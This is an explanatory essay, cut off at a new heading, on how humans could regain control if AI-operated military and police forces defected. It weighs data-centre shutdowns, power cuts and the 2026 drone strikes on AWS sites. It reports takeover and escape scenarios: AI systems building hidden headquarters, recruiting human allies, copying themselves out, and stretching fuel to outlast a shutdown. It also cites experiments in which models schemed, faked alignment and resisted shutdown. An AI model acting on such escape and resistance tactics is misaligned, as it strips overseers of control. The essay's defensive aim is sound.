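# What humans could still do if AI-operated military and police forces stopped obeying

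## The situation after automated forces stop obeying

In a defection of automated forces, many AI-operated military and police machines would stop obeying their human commanders at once and act against them. This could happen only in a country that had handed much of its fighting and policing to such machines. No country has done so and no defection has happened, so claims about one rest on argument, engineering studies, the record of past wars and blackouts, and exercises in which officials play through an imagined crisis. The practical questions are what force people would still have and whether using it would itself be a catastrophe.

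In a defection, the machines keep working, and the units that would normally step in have defected too. Machines that only freeze leave a country undefended, but they do not fight the people who come to repair them. A single robot that attacks its handlers is an accident that other units can deal with. A defection is an armed version of what researchers call loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". Plans for using force only make sense in the "extremely costly" cases, where control can still be regained.

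A country could end up in this position without choosing it. In a scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), governments buy drones to spare soldiers' lives and save money. Human operators command the fleets remotely at first, then hand almost all control to the software as it gets better at steering large groups at once. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) adds that a state that keeps relying on people for its defence may fall behind a rival that does not. These arguments about incentives don't show that any state will hand over that much control.

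### Why many systems might defect together

A human mutiny has to spread from person to person, and at each step someone can stay loyal or report it. Machines that run copies of one model face far fewer of these obstacles. If something in the model's training leads one copy to turn on its commanders in a certain situation, other copies will tend to do the same in that situation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar problem in civilian life, where a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it. A shared software update could also affect many machines at once. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the American think tank RAND, warns that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving an adversary,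 and that an attacker could exploit one flaw common to many of them.

Buying AI systems from several suppliers is probably a weaker precaution than one would hope, because models from different companies can fail in the same way. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites findings that models from different providers pick the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of language-model agents in financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies, the kind a defence ministry would presumably buy, failed more alike than two weak models from the same company.

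These studies of wrong answers and bad trades show that one trigger can push systems from different makers in the same direction at the same moment. In a defection, the shared behaviour would also have to be hostile and to last, which the studies did not test. A partial defection, in which some machines keep obeying, seems at least as plausible as a complete one. It might not help commanders much at first, since they would have no quick way to tell which machines were still obeying.

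Automated forces could also stop obeying for reasons unrelated to their training. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists ways in which people could seize an AI-controlled military, including political subversion, backdoors, cyberwarfare and instructions hidden in the software by insiders. Gruetzemacher distinguishes adversarial loss of control, where an AI system intentionally undermines human control, from accidental loss of control, where tightly linked systems can behave in ways that resemble an attack but follow no strategy. On the first day, all of these may look the same to a general whose orders have no effect. The differences emerge later, because a human faction controlling the machines can bargain and fear punishment.

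### The loss of soldiers and police

When someone resists an order, a government ordinarily sends people to enforce it. Loyal regiments put down a mutinous one, and police officers enter the building of a company that refuses to switch something off. After automated forces defect, the government has to enforce its orders against the same machines it relied on for enforcement.

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes the same dependence from the citizens' side. A government cannot antagonise its soldiers and police too far, or do too much harm to the population they come from, because they can overthrow it or let others do so. Individual officers and organisations can also refuse particular orders. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the point that dictators today depend on people who can abandon them, and that a police force of drones and robots could end that dependence.

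Both works mainly discuss the risk that automation makes rulers too strong, but it could also leave them too weak if the machines stop obeying. According to *Gradual Disempowerment*, AI officials appeal to a state because they do not "challenge authority based on personal convictions", provided the state controls them successfully. If that control fails, a ruler who replaced soldiers with machines will have removed the people who might have disobeyed him, along with those who might have obeyed him when the machines did not.

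Rebuilding a human force would take time, and the force would be outnumbered. Vermeer and colleagues project that robots of all kinds will vastly outnumber the American officials responsible for overseeing them and protecting the public. Their projection covers civilian robots such as delivery drones and self-driving cars, so it doesn't give a ratio of military robots to soldiers. They also point out that people trained to make repairs might be scarce after a large robot attack if robots had already taken over that work. The same applies to soldiering, because a country that stops training infantry will have few instructors left when it wants infantry again.

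### Residual options, denial and coercion

A residual option is a means of force that people can still use after defection without the AI systems' cooperation. The candidates are destroying data centres, shutting down electricity, cutting communications, and fighting with crewed, non-networked or nuclear weapons. One can test a candidate by tracing the steps from a person's order to its physical effect. If any step requires an AI system to act, the option may be unavailable when needed. A missile battery with a human commander fails this test if AI software has to release the missile.

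In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling distinguished two ways of using force, which differ in how much one side has to know about the other. With brute force, one side takes what it wants, as when an army occupies a hill without needing the defenders' agreement. The power to hurt works through threats, and it succeeds best when the other side gives in to avoid the harm, so that nobody has to carry out the threat.

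Denial is a form of brute force that physically takes away what an opponent needs to act, whether or not the opponent changes its mind. Coercion means changing an opponent's behaviour by threatening harm that it can avoid by complying. The same act can serve either purpose. A government could cut the electricity to a base to deny it to the machines there, or it could threaten to do so unless the machines stand down, which would be attempted coercion.

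Coercion works only if the opponent values something the threat endangers, receives the threat, believes it, and believes that complying will avert the harm. These conditions often hold between human governments, and diplomats have long practice in judging when they do. If AI forces had just defected, nobody would know whether any of these conditions held, and the government might not even know whether it faced one opponent or thousands.

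Denial needs none of this, but people must know what the machines run on and be able to reach it. Engineers can study both in advance, which makes denial the sounder basis for a plan, even if the plan might also deter. Gruetzemacher leans towards the same view. He borrows the idea of an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe responses, from Schelling and the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, but notes that in AI incidents the ladder is less for signalling than for keeping the response proportionate and settling who may authorise each step.

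### An invented country

Halvia is a fictional country and does not represent a real one. Over about fifteen years, it replaced most of its soldiers and police with machines. One morning, the machines stop obeying and begin to act against the government.

Its ground robots are remotely run forces that patrol the cities, staff the checkpoints and guard public buildings. The robots carry sensors, motors and weapons but not the computers that direct them. Those computers are in data centres and send their decisions to the robots over a link.

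Its drones are self-contained forces. They watch the borders and the coast, carry the computing they need, and can act without a link.

A minority of Halvia's units still have human crews, and these units still obey orders. Their vehicles, guns and radios are a generation or two old, and the defence ministry had meant to retire them. Much of this equipment consists of legacy weapons, older weapons that people can operate without networks, remote updates or AI software.

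Cutting communications may stop a ground robot that relies on a distant computer for its decisions but leave a drone with onboard computing still flying. Vermeer and colleagues list onboard computing, high mobility and dexterous manipulation among the features that, in combination, could make robots with human-level AI a systemic vulnerability. Real machines will often fall between the two types. A drone might steer itself, for example, but depend on a distant computer to choose where it goes.

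Halvia's forces are far more automated than those of any existing state. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (June 2026) still treated this change as a future one, predicting that military leaders "will inevitably conclude" that faster and potentially cheaper AI systems should replace human operators. It suggests that each nation might insist that its adversaries keep human control over their military systems, which only makes sense if they still have it. There is more evidence that AI systems might disobey. Gruetzemacher (May 2026) cites experiments in which AI systems schemed, pretended to share their trainers' aims and resisted shutdown, and he judges that such behaviour could feasibly let the next generation of systems operate outside human control. Those experiments tested AI models rather than fielded weapons.

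### What others have written about it

Little has been written about what people could do after automated forces stop obeying. Gruetzemacher calls the field nascent and says the most relevant work appeared in the past year or so.

An earlier starting point is Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes. Karnofsky argues that AI systems would not need superhuman intelligence to defeat humanity, because they could win on numbers. Drawing on a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra, he supposes that training the first human-level system takes $10^{30}$ computing operations and that running one copy takes $10^{14}$ operations per second. The computing power that trained the system could then run it for

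$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years},$$

which amounts to several hundred million copies working for a year each. That is more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces. The inputs are guesses about a system that nobody had built, though they would have to be off by a factor of more than 100 before the copies numbered no more than the American military.

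AI copies that exist only in a data centre have no physical force, and people could unplug the servers. Karnofsky grants that this would make things harder for the AI systems, but he expects a large population of them to secure some computers against shutdown. If they already operate many drones and other military equipment, he thinks that defending a piece of territory could be "pretty straightforward". Halvia starts with AI systems already operating such equipment. Karnofsky assumes that the systems coordinate against humans and does not argue for this in this essay.

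In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three ways a government might respond to an AI that has spread around the world or soon will, can survive without human maintainers, and threatens both human well-being and the continuity of the US government. The first is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), the burst of electromagnetic energy from a nuclear explosion far above the ground. The second is a shutdown of the global Internet. The third is special-purpose AI tools that would crowd out or hunt down the hostile system, but these would not count as a residual option because they depend on another AI system obeying people. Vermeer concludes that existing countermeasures are unlikely to work reliably, that governments should coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention therefore matters most.

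Vermeer chose his options by two criteria: they could conceivably have global reach, and the United States could feasibly carry them out alone and at short notice. These criteria exclude much of what Halvia would try first. He leaves aside cutting power to data centres and splitting up networks because they are local, and efforts to deter, coerce or persuade an AI because they are not technical. In a footnote, he also excludes strikes on power or computing sites and high-powered microwave attacks, because what he describes as a cursory examination suggested that they would be hard to scale to the whole world.

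Vermeer excludes these measures without finding that they would fail. He says they are probably critical to an overall strategy, and that where authorities can identify specific targets, options such as cutting power to a cluster of data centres or a region would probably be better than HEMP. His pessimism therefore applies only partly to Halvia. The machines Halvia has to stop are on its own soil, so a measure that reaches one country may be enough. If the software behind them also runs on computers abroad, that measure would not be enough, and Halvia would face the problem Vermeer describes with far fewer resources than the United States.

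Gruetzemacher, a peer reviewer of Vermeer's paper, covers several of the missing measures. He divides the response into containment, which means stopping an AI system from operating freely without necessarily removing every copy, and neutralisation, which means removing the threat so that people can safely restore power and networks. His containment measures range from isolating a single facility, through shutting down networks and computing, to cutting off power and production across wide areas. For the most extreme measures, he accepts catastrophic collateral damage in order to avert something worse.

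He mostly leaves out how a government would detect and verify the loss of control, and he does not address the geopolitics. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that confused early stage with RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise, which was run four times. In each run, a mock committee of the US National Security Council had to work out what a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents meant and what to recommend to the president.

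## The argument that AI forces depend on things humans can destroy

Plans for regaining control by force start from the fact that machines need supplies. A robot with an empty battery can't fight until it is recharged, and a data centre can't run without electricity. If people can cut off those supplies, they may not have to outfight or outwit the machines.

Getting from that fact to a residual option that would work takes four premises:

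1. AI forces need electricity, computing, communication links, repair and production to keep operating.
2. People can find these things and reach them with means that the AI systems do not control.
3. People can do so before the AI systems have substitutes.
4. The loss hurts the AI forces more than it hurts people's ability to survive and fight on.

The argument fails if any of these four premises is false, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the others. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the ones above it are true, should give the whole argument only about 41 percent ($0.8^4$). *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) applies the same standard to the opposite kind of argument and requires separate support for each step between an AI system's first failure and the end of humanity.

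Whether people can find and reach the supplies depends on the target, and may differ between data centres, power grids and networks. Whether losing them hurts the machines more than the population depends largely on what a long blackout does to people. Vermeer makes that comparison a condition for using HEMP. If an AI could recover through shielded robots or backed-up systems, people would have wrecked the computing, communications and power they needed to fight it. The premises about need and timing apply to every kind of denial.

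### Five survival dependencies

Gruetzemacher uses the term "survival dependencies" for the infrastructure that an advanced AI system needs to survive and operate. He names five kinds and allows that there may be more. Data centres run the models, networks carry their decisions and let copies coordinate, autonomous robots act on the physical world, production replaces what breaks, and power generation and distribution keep the other four running. He orders the five roughly by how much collateral damage a shutdown would do, from data centres, which would do the least, to power, which would do the most.

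According to Gruetzemacher, an AI system needs all five to function globally, but some of them alone are enough for it to survive in one locality or region. He doesn't specify which ones, or for how long. Halvia's machines only have to hold one territory, so local survival is what matters there. The table estimates both for Halvia's two kinds of force. The times are rough inferences from how such machines work, since nobody has ever cut off a defecting AI army.

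| What the force loses | Remotely run ground robots | Self-contained drones |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Stop almost at once, apart from any simple fallback behaviour | Keep fighting, without central planning or new software |
| Networks | Stop almost at once, for the same reason | Keep fighting, but coordinate poorly |
| Robots that charge, load and repair | Hours to days, unless people do this work | One flight or a few, unless people do this work |
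| Production | Weeks to years, depending on stores and losses | Weeks to years, depending on stores and losses |
| Electricity from any source | Hours, or less if the data centre or the link fails first | One flight on a battery, longer for drones that burn fuel |

A self-contained force can therefore operate for a long time without data centres and networks, and without production until its stores run out. It can't operate for long without energy, but diesel generators and solar panels can supply that without the grid. Military bases often have generators because their planners expect blackouts. These sources can keep a few dozen drones running much longer than a large AI data centre, which can draw as much power as a city.

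Gruetzemacher also warns that people may be unable to tell which infrastructure a hostile system is using, and might then have to disrupt infrastructure indiscriminately. He says this possibility is behind much of his worry about collateral damage.

### Halvia's drones without a data centre

Suppose Halvia's remaining human units destroy the data centres that direct the ground robots. The robots at the checkpoints stop, but the drones over the border keep flying and shooting. An official who expected the whole force to stop would get the impression that AI forces do not need data centres.

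A small battery-powered drone usually flies for less than an hour on a charge, and a large one that burns fuel can stay up for a day or more. Either kind then has to land so that someone or something can recharge or refuel it, load its ammunition and replace its worn parts. How long the drones can keep operating depends on who does this work.

If human technicians service the drones between flights, they can walk away, and the drones can't fly again after their current flight unless they can force the technicians to stay. If Halvia's ground robots do the servicing, losing the data centre also leaves the drones without a ground crew, even though they don't need the data centre in the air. If self-contained robots do it, the drones can keep fighting until the stores are empty.

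The drones need supplies in all three cases, as the argument assumes, but the delay between cutting off those supplies and stopping the drones could be an hour or many months. The people who cut the supplies have to live through that delay with armed drones overhead. The drones could also use the time to capture fuel, chargers and workshops, so a count of their stores on the first day may underestimate how long they can keep operating.

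### Whether an AI that killed people would doom itself

In 2022 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would look at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead within the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, replied in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* that both sides can lose a conflict. (TAI stands for transformative AI.)

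AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed all the people in its supply chain would destroy the system that keeps it running. AI systems run on electricity from a grid. People run the power plants, and other people make replacements for the many parts that break. The graphics processors (GPUs) that do much of AI's computing last about five to seven years. Making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, with steps spread across many places and only a few key firms at each. Engineers carry much of the know-how in their heads and pass it on through apprenticeship, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

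AI Impacts accepts that a sufficiently capable AI might work all of this out for itself, but thinks the AI could only be confident after testing, because otherwise its future would depend on skills it had never tried. Robots with hands as good as human ones would reduce the risk without removing it, since most people have such hands and still find particular trades hard to learn. People would also notice an AI testing itself, by maintaining its own grid or making its own chips, much more easily than an AI hiding its intentions.

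The AI could instead force or persuade skilled people to keep working until it had learned what they know. AI Impacts thinks this would be significantly harder than winning over a small, chosen group, because the AI would need all the relevant people, in many countries.

The argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals and therefore a reason to survive. AI Impacts is not sure that an AI would have such goals, but adds that one without them would also have less reason to kill everyone in pursuit of power. It does not rule out a murder-suicide, in which an AI destroys people and itself. A military force that stopped obeying because of a faulty update could do something similar, since it might not have long-term goals either.

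Vermeer's team at RAND had earlier studied whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or climate change, and he described their related findings in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). They concluded that the AI would need four things: the objective, control of the key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without human support. Some people would survive the initial disaster, so the AI would have to keep acting to kill them after society had begun to collapse.

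Both arguments are about an AI that kills everybody, which is much harder than holding Halvia. Machines that defect in one country can leave most of the population alive, and most of the chip industry is in other countries. The machines could run short of imported parts if other governments stopped the trade, but the engineers abroad would still be alive and making those parts.

The machines would also wear out too slowly to help a government in an emergency. If a data centre's processors last five years and fail at a steady rate, 60 percent of them still work after two years. A commenter on the AI Impacts piece complained that it overstates the AI's difficulties because it never tries to solve them from the AI's side, and so misses partial fixes. One such fix would be to run only the most important work and keep the other processors as spares.

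Forcing people to work is also easier in one country. The armed machines in Halvia would need only the staff of one power grid. The Ukrainian staff of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant kept operating it after Russian troops seized it in March 2022. A comment on *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to the RAND study, adds that an AI already in control is in no hurry and could keep people working for as long as it needed them.

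AI Impacts gives a reason AI systems might keep some people alive, and a reason to doubt that they could do without people for decades. But a country whose army has just defected needs something that works within days or weeks.

### Securing equipment and allies first

In his essay on Cold Takes, Karnofsky concedes that if everyone could see that AI systems were trying to defeat humanity, people could attack or shut down the few areas where most of the servers are, and there would suddenly be far fewer AIs. He concludes that the AIs would first need to obtain a "headquarters", meaning property they control, where they can safely run servers and factories and build robots and other military equipment.

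He describes several ways AIs could get one. They could recruit people through deception, threats, or sincere promises of better treatment later. These allies could rent servers and buy land in their own names, so the authorities would see only human property. AIs could also exploit security holes in a company's servers and make it look as if they were still doing the company's work. AIs that already operated military equipment could make a deal with a government to help them defend a site.

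Karnofsky thinks a headquarters, once it existed, could expand, gaining enough weapons and human allies that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many fairly small countries today. A huge number of AIs could fit into a small space, possibly underground, or be spread across many sites. Until the AIs were ready, they would mostly behave well. Karnofsky compares them to a population on the verge of revolt, which mostly avoids isolated, doomed attacks and waits for a real chance of winning.

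If he is right, people would learn about the threat only after it was too late to stop it by cutting off supplies alone. He calls the scenarios speculative and offers them as examples, but they have a weakness he doesn't dwell on. Many AI copies and human accomplices would have to keep a secret for a long time while running factories that take deliveries and draw power. The headquarters would also still need electricity and parts. His reply therefore casts doubt on whether people would act in time, but it doesn't show that AI forces could do without supplies.

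In his worst case, Vermeer assumes that the AI can already do without human maintainers, but he presents no evidence that such a system exists or soon will. Such an AI would still need power and computers, and HEMP is a way of attacking both.

Whether AI forces need human maintainers matters most after people first attack their power supply. If only people can repair the damage, they decide when the machines get power back, as long as nobody forces them to make the repairs. If robots can do the repairs, people can keep the power off only by doing damage faster than the robots can fix it.

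### The window before redundancy

Timing is also central to Gruetzemacher's classification of hostile AI systems, which rates each system on its strategic capability and on how deeply it has embedded itself in infrastructure. He calls the stage when a system is highly capable but not yet embedded the self-exfiltration window. Self-exfiltration means a system copies itself out of its developer's control. A system in this window has recently begun to operate independently, but it has not yet set up redundant infrastructure or spread to many places. It still depends on computers and networks that people can identify, so shutting those down could stop it.

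Gruetzemacher calls the window narrow but gives no figure for its length. After it closes, the same system becomes the worst case in his scheme, a deeply entrenched system that may control money or physical assets and will have prepared for attempts to contain it.

One form of redundancy is a hidden copy. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that stores pieces of itself on many consumer devices and starts up again when people relax their emergency measures. He grants that such a system might need excessive computing power and respond very slowly. It would be a poor substitute for a working data centre during the fighting, because a robot at a checkpoint can't wait long for its next instruction. The danger would come later, when people restored power and networks before they had fully neutralised the system.

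Unlike an escaped model, Halvia's defecting army has bases, stores and weapons from the first morning, because the government provided them. By Gruetzemacher's measure, its machines are already deeply embedded, and the window may have closed years before they defected.

How much of the window remains depends on why the machines defected. If a shared fault caused the defection, they will not have prepared for it. They will have the stores that Halvia's logistics officers issued to them and no hidden factories. If they were waiting for a good moment, as Karnofsky expects, they would have secured substitutes first. But Gruetzemacher argues that even a scheming system might move too early. If it knows its developers will soon replace it, it may take significant risks because it could lose its only chance by waiting.

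### When robots take over repair and manufacture

Every repair that robots learn to make gives a defecting force more time, and simple arithmetic shows how the time grows. Suppose Halvia's drones have a stock $S$ of some part and use up $c$ of them a month, while the machines can make $p$ a month for themselves. As long as $p$ is smaller than $c$, the stock lasts

$$T = \frac{S}{c - p}\ \text{months}.$$

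Suppose the machines have 1,000 parts in store and use 50 a month. The stock lasts 20 months if they can make none, 40 months if they can make 25 a month, and 200 months, or more than 16 years, if they can make 45. If they can make 50, it never runs out. The pattern doesn't depend on these particular figures. Going from making none of the parts they need to making half adds 20 months, and going from half to nine-tenths adds another 160. A government that watched automation advance at a steady pace could easily miss how fast this option was disappearing near the end.

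The calculation covers one part, but a drone needs many. The force stops when it runs out of any essential part, so its endurance is the smallest value of $T$ among those parts. Machines that can make everything except battery cells are still limited by their stock of battery cells. This central point of AI Impacts' argument is sound. Machines may be unable to make advanced chips for a long time, but chips wear out so slowly that they are a weak constraint in a short war.

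Some people expect the gaps to close quickly. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagines superintelligent AI systems in a data centre guiding today's best robots as they weld, screw and build. As an intermediate step, AI systems could coach unskilled workers through construction tasks by phone. He sees enormous pressure to build an economy that works this way, because whoever did so first would gain great economic and military advantages.

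Both of Kokotajlo's steps would leave people with some leverage. Workers who take the AI's instructions by phone could refuse to follow them, although the AI would no longer depend on a few irreplaceable engineers. If a data centre controls the robots, losing it would stop the repair robots as well as the robot soldiers. Cutting off what the AI forces depend on becomes much harder when the repair robots carry their own computers.

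Commercial pressure also weakens AI Impacts' point that people would notice an AI practising these skills. An AI that secretly took over a chip factory would cause alarm, but if companies automate chip-making and power-line repair for profit, the practice happens openly and looks like ordinary business.

Forecasts of when machines could manage without people vary so widely that a defence ministry could not plan around any date. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes as a milestone an AI population that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans, and thinks this is plausible within five to ten years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she debates the question with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who thinks it might never happen. They discuss the skills of humanoid robots, the profit motive and the know-how that nobody has written down.

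Whether armies are fully automated before or after AI becomes self-sufficient may matter more than when either happens. In a separate post, Ajeya Cotra describes a stage at which every country relies wholly on an entirely automated military and AI systems could trivially take over the world. She places this stage well after AI becomes barely self-sufficient. If she is right, a country with a fully automated army would face machines that could already repair and replace themselves, and destroying what they depend on would work least well when people had no other option. Halvia automated its army before its factories and kept some human crews. That order seems possible, because a defence ministry can buy drones long before anyone can run a chip plant without engineers, but it isn't guaranteed.

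People could watch for the change without knowing anything about an AI system's intentions. These are some of the facts that would show it:

- A power company routinely restores supply after storms without sending a human crew.
- A large data centre runs for a year while robots replace all of its failed hardware.
- A factory uses robots to build robots and also to repair its own machinery.
- A chip plant opens a new production line without experienced engineers.
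- An army closes the workshops where people maintained its drones, or lets automated bases hold years' worth of spare parts instead of weeks'.

No single item on the list would settle whether humans could still stop an AI-operated force, because one missing part can be enough to stop it. The worrying case is one in which robots do all the work, from running the power plant to finishing the drone, and the people who used to do it have retired without training anyone.

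A government could also keep a dependency in place on purpose. Gruetzemacher suggests that autonomous robots should need periodic cryptographic authorisation, a digital permission that only human-controlled infrastructure can renew. The robots' hardware would enforce the requirement, so their software could not override it. Even robots that could build and repair one another would then stop when the permission lapsed. He offers this as an example that experts would have to improve. Armed forces have reason to resist it, because an enemy that destroyed the authorising sites could disarm the country's robots.

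## Destroying or disconnecting data centres

The data centres look easier to take away than anything else Halvia's machines depend on. They are large, they can't move, and they use so much electricity that the power company can hardly overlook them. Losing them would stop the ground robots almost at once, and a government could disable them without blacking out a whole region. The mildest way is for an operator to switch a site off. If that fails, people outside could cut its power, and if that fails too, they could destroy it.

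### How large and how concentrated they are

The largest AI data centre known in late 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks these sites, estimated that its computing hardware could draw 1,246 megawatts (MW), compared with an average of about 800 MW for the city of San Diego. The next four sites ranged from 636 to 1,037 MW. The 99 sites in Epoch's database had a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts for hardware alone, or 20.4 gigawatts with cooling and other equipment, which is nearly twice New York City's peak demand.

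Data centres this large are hard to hide, and Epoch finds them through satellite images, permits and company announcements. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, Epoch estimates that about 80 percent of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The record power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the largest site that Epoch tracks should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

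Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. But the hardware is spread across many sites. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the 86 sites in its database in September 2026 held an estimated 44 percent of global AI computing power. Some of the rest is in sites below 100 MW, which are harder to find.

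The giant sites exist largely to train new models and to serve millions of customers. An army that only has to run a model it already has may need much less. Colossus 2 holds the equivalent of 1,475,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, so each H100's worth of computing takes about 845 watts. Suppose Halvia has 100,000 ground robots and steering each one keeps one H100 busy. The whole force then needs

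$$100{,}000 \times 845\ \text{W} \approx 85\ \text{MW},$$

or about 7 percent of Colossus 2. One chip per robot is an invented figure, and the real one could easily be ten times higher or lower. But a load of 85 MW would fit into ten unremarkable buildings. The figures for the world's largest sites therefore make a defecting army look easier to switch off than it might be.

Halvia's defence ministry has one advantage over Epoch. It ordered and paid for the buildings, so its records will list every site that the machines were supposed to use.

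### Switching a site off from inside

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) considers how governments could stop dangerous AI work, including in an emergency. The three researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that regards advanced AI as an extinction risk. They describe shutdown as "relatively technically straightforward" as long as the AI systems are only in data centres. They see no technological hurdle to building-level controls, such as kill switches for the chips, but they consider controls inside the chips and controls that work through software far from ready.

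They rated the technology and assumed that someone could reach the switch. In Halvia, armed robots guard the building. A technician already inside when the machines defect may be able to act within minutes, while one who arrives an hour later may not get in. The kind of switch matters too. A software shutdown command works only if the computers accept it, whereas a circuit breaker pulled by hand cuts the power regardless.

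The technician could also unplug the site's outside network lines and leave the computers running, which would still stop the ground robots. This is easier to undo than a strike, and it keeps the site's data intact. Only limiting the network traffic would probably not be enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes limiting how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips. The limit would be too tight for the chips to join others in training a model but loose enough for them to answer questions in text. An order to a robot can be as short as a text answer, so an army might still operate under such a limit, although it would struggle to receive the robots' video.

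People may hesitate to cut a data centre's power even when they can reach the breaker. If the same building runs hospital records and bank payments, shutting down the military AI also shuts those down. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect this disruption to keep growing as more people's livelihoods come to depend on AI. A government could limit it by housing military AI in separate buildings, so that officials wouldn't have to debate the effect on hospitals before a shutdown.

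### Cutting a site's power

If nobody inside can switch a data centre off, people outside can try to cut its electricity. However, data centres have backup power, because operators would lose customers if ordinary power failures shut them down. Batteries supply power for the few minutes that diesel generators need to start. The generators can then commonly run for a day or more on stored fuel, and longer if more is delivered.

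An AI system that controlled the site could extend it further by doing less. Fuel that lasts $D$ days at full load lasts roughly

$$T = \frac{D}{f}\ \text{days}$$

when the site runs at a fraction $f$ of its load. Suppose one of Halvia's data centres has fuel for two days. If the machines drop everything except the tenth of the work that steers the robots, the fuel lasts about 20 days. Cooling and other fixed loads would shorten this somewhat. In a building that also serves civilians, the hospitals and banks would presumably lose their computing on the first day, while the robots kept theirs.

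On-site power plants are a bigger obstacle than backup generators. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) covers more than 350 publicly announced projects that would each need over 100 MW. The largest are AI campuses of several gigawatts whose developers plan to build and run their own off-grid power supply. Others plan to combine grid power with smaller plants on site. Developers have commercial reasons for generating power on site, such as long waits for a grid connection. North America accounts for 80 percent of the power in the 2025 proposals. Some of the projects will never be built, but grid operators will not be able to turn off those that are built with their own power supply.

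A data centre with its own power plant still needs fuel, unless the plant runs on sun or wind, so people could in principle stop the supply further upstream. That takes longer and may cut off homes that use the same fuel. A government that wanted to keep the option of disconnecting its military data centres could require them to take their power through a connection that people control by hand. Generals would object, with some reason, that a foreign enemy could use the same connection to cut the power.

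### The strikes on Amazon's data centres in 2026

The clearest evidence on physical destruction comes from the war that began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Another drone came down near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. The Uptime Institute called this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it chose the Bahrain site because AWS hosts US military work there. AWS declined to comment on that claim.

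AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and networks. This lets a region survive the loss of one zone, but the drones knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE at once. Rented servers, storage and databases failed, along with services that ran on them, including those of three large banks, two payments firms and the ride-hailing app Careem.

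Much of the harm came after the explosions. AWS reported structural damage, interrupted power and, in some places, water damage from fighting the fires, according to Associated Press reporting in FOX LA's *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers expose cloud industry’s vulnerability*. Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) adds that power was cut because of the fire risk, and the operator had to wait for permission before it could safely restore it.

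Engineers restored some functions with software fixes that did not need the buildings to be fully working, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*. Other functions had to wait for repairs. The National's *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network knocked out* (2026) reports two disruptions in Bahrain in March and the loss of another zone in April, after which the whole region was unavailable.

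On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS said it could not restore access to its Bahrain region or to one of its three UAE zones, and that it had "exhausted every option" for recovering the data customers had left in Bahrain (Reuters, in The Times of Israel, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*). AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. Some customers' data is permanently lost, as Markovic (2026) notes in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*.

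A few drones disabled large commercial data centres for half a year or longer. A complete rebuild could take longer, since new AI data centres have taken between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026).

Most customers in Bahrain moved their work to other regions between the first strike in March and the loss of the second zone in April, and others restored it later from backups. Moving the work took people weeks, even with the company's help. An AI system that detected the destruction of one of its data centres could start copying itself elsewhere within a minute. A government that destroyed Halvia's sites one at a time would give the machines the same chance to move that the Bahraini customers had.

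### The sabotage argument between states

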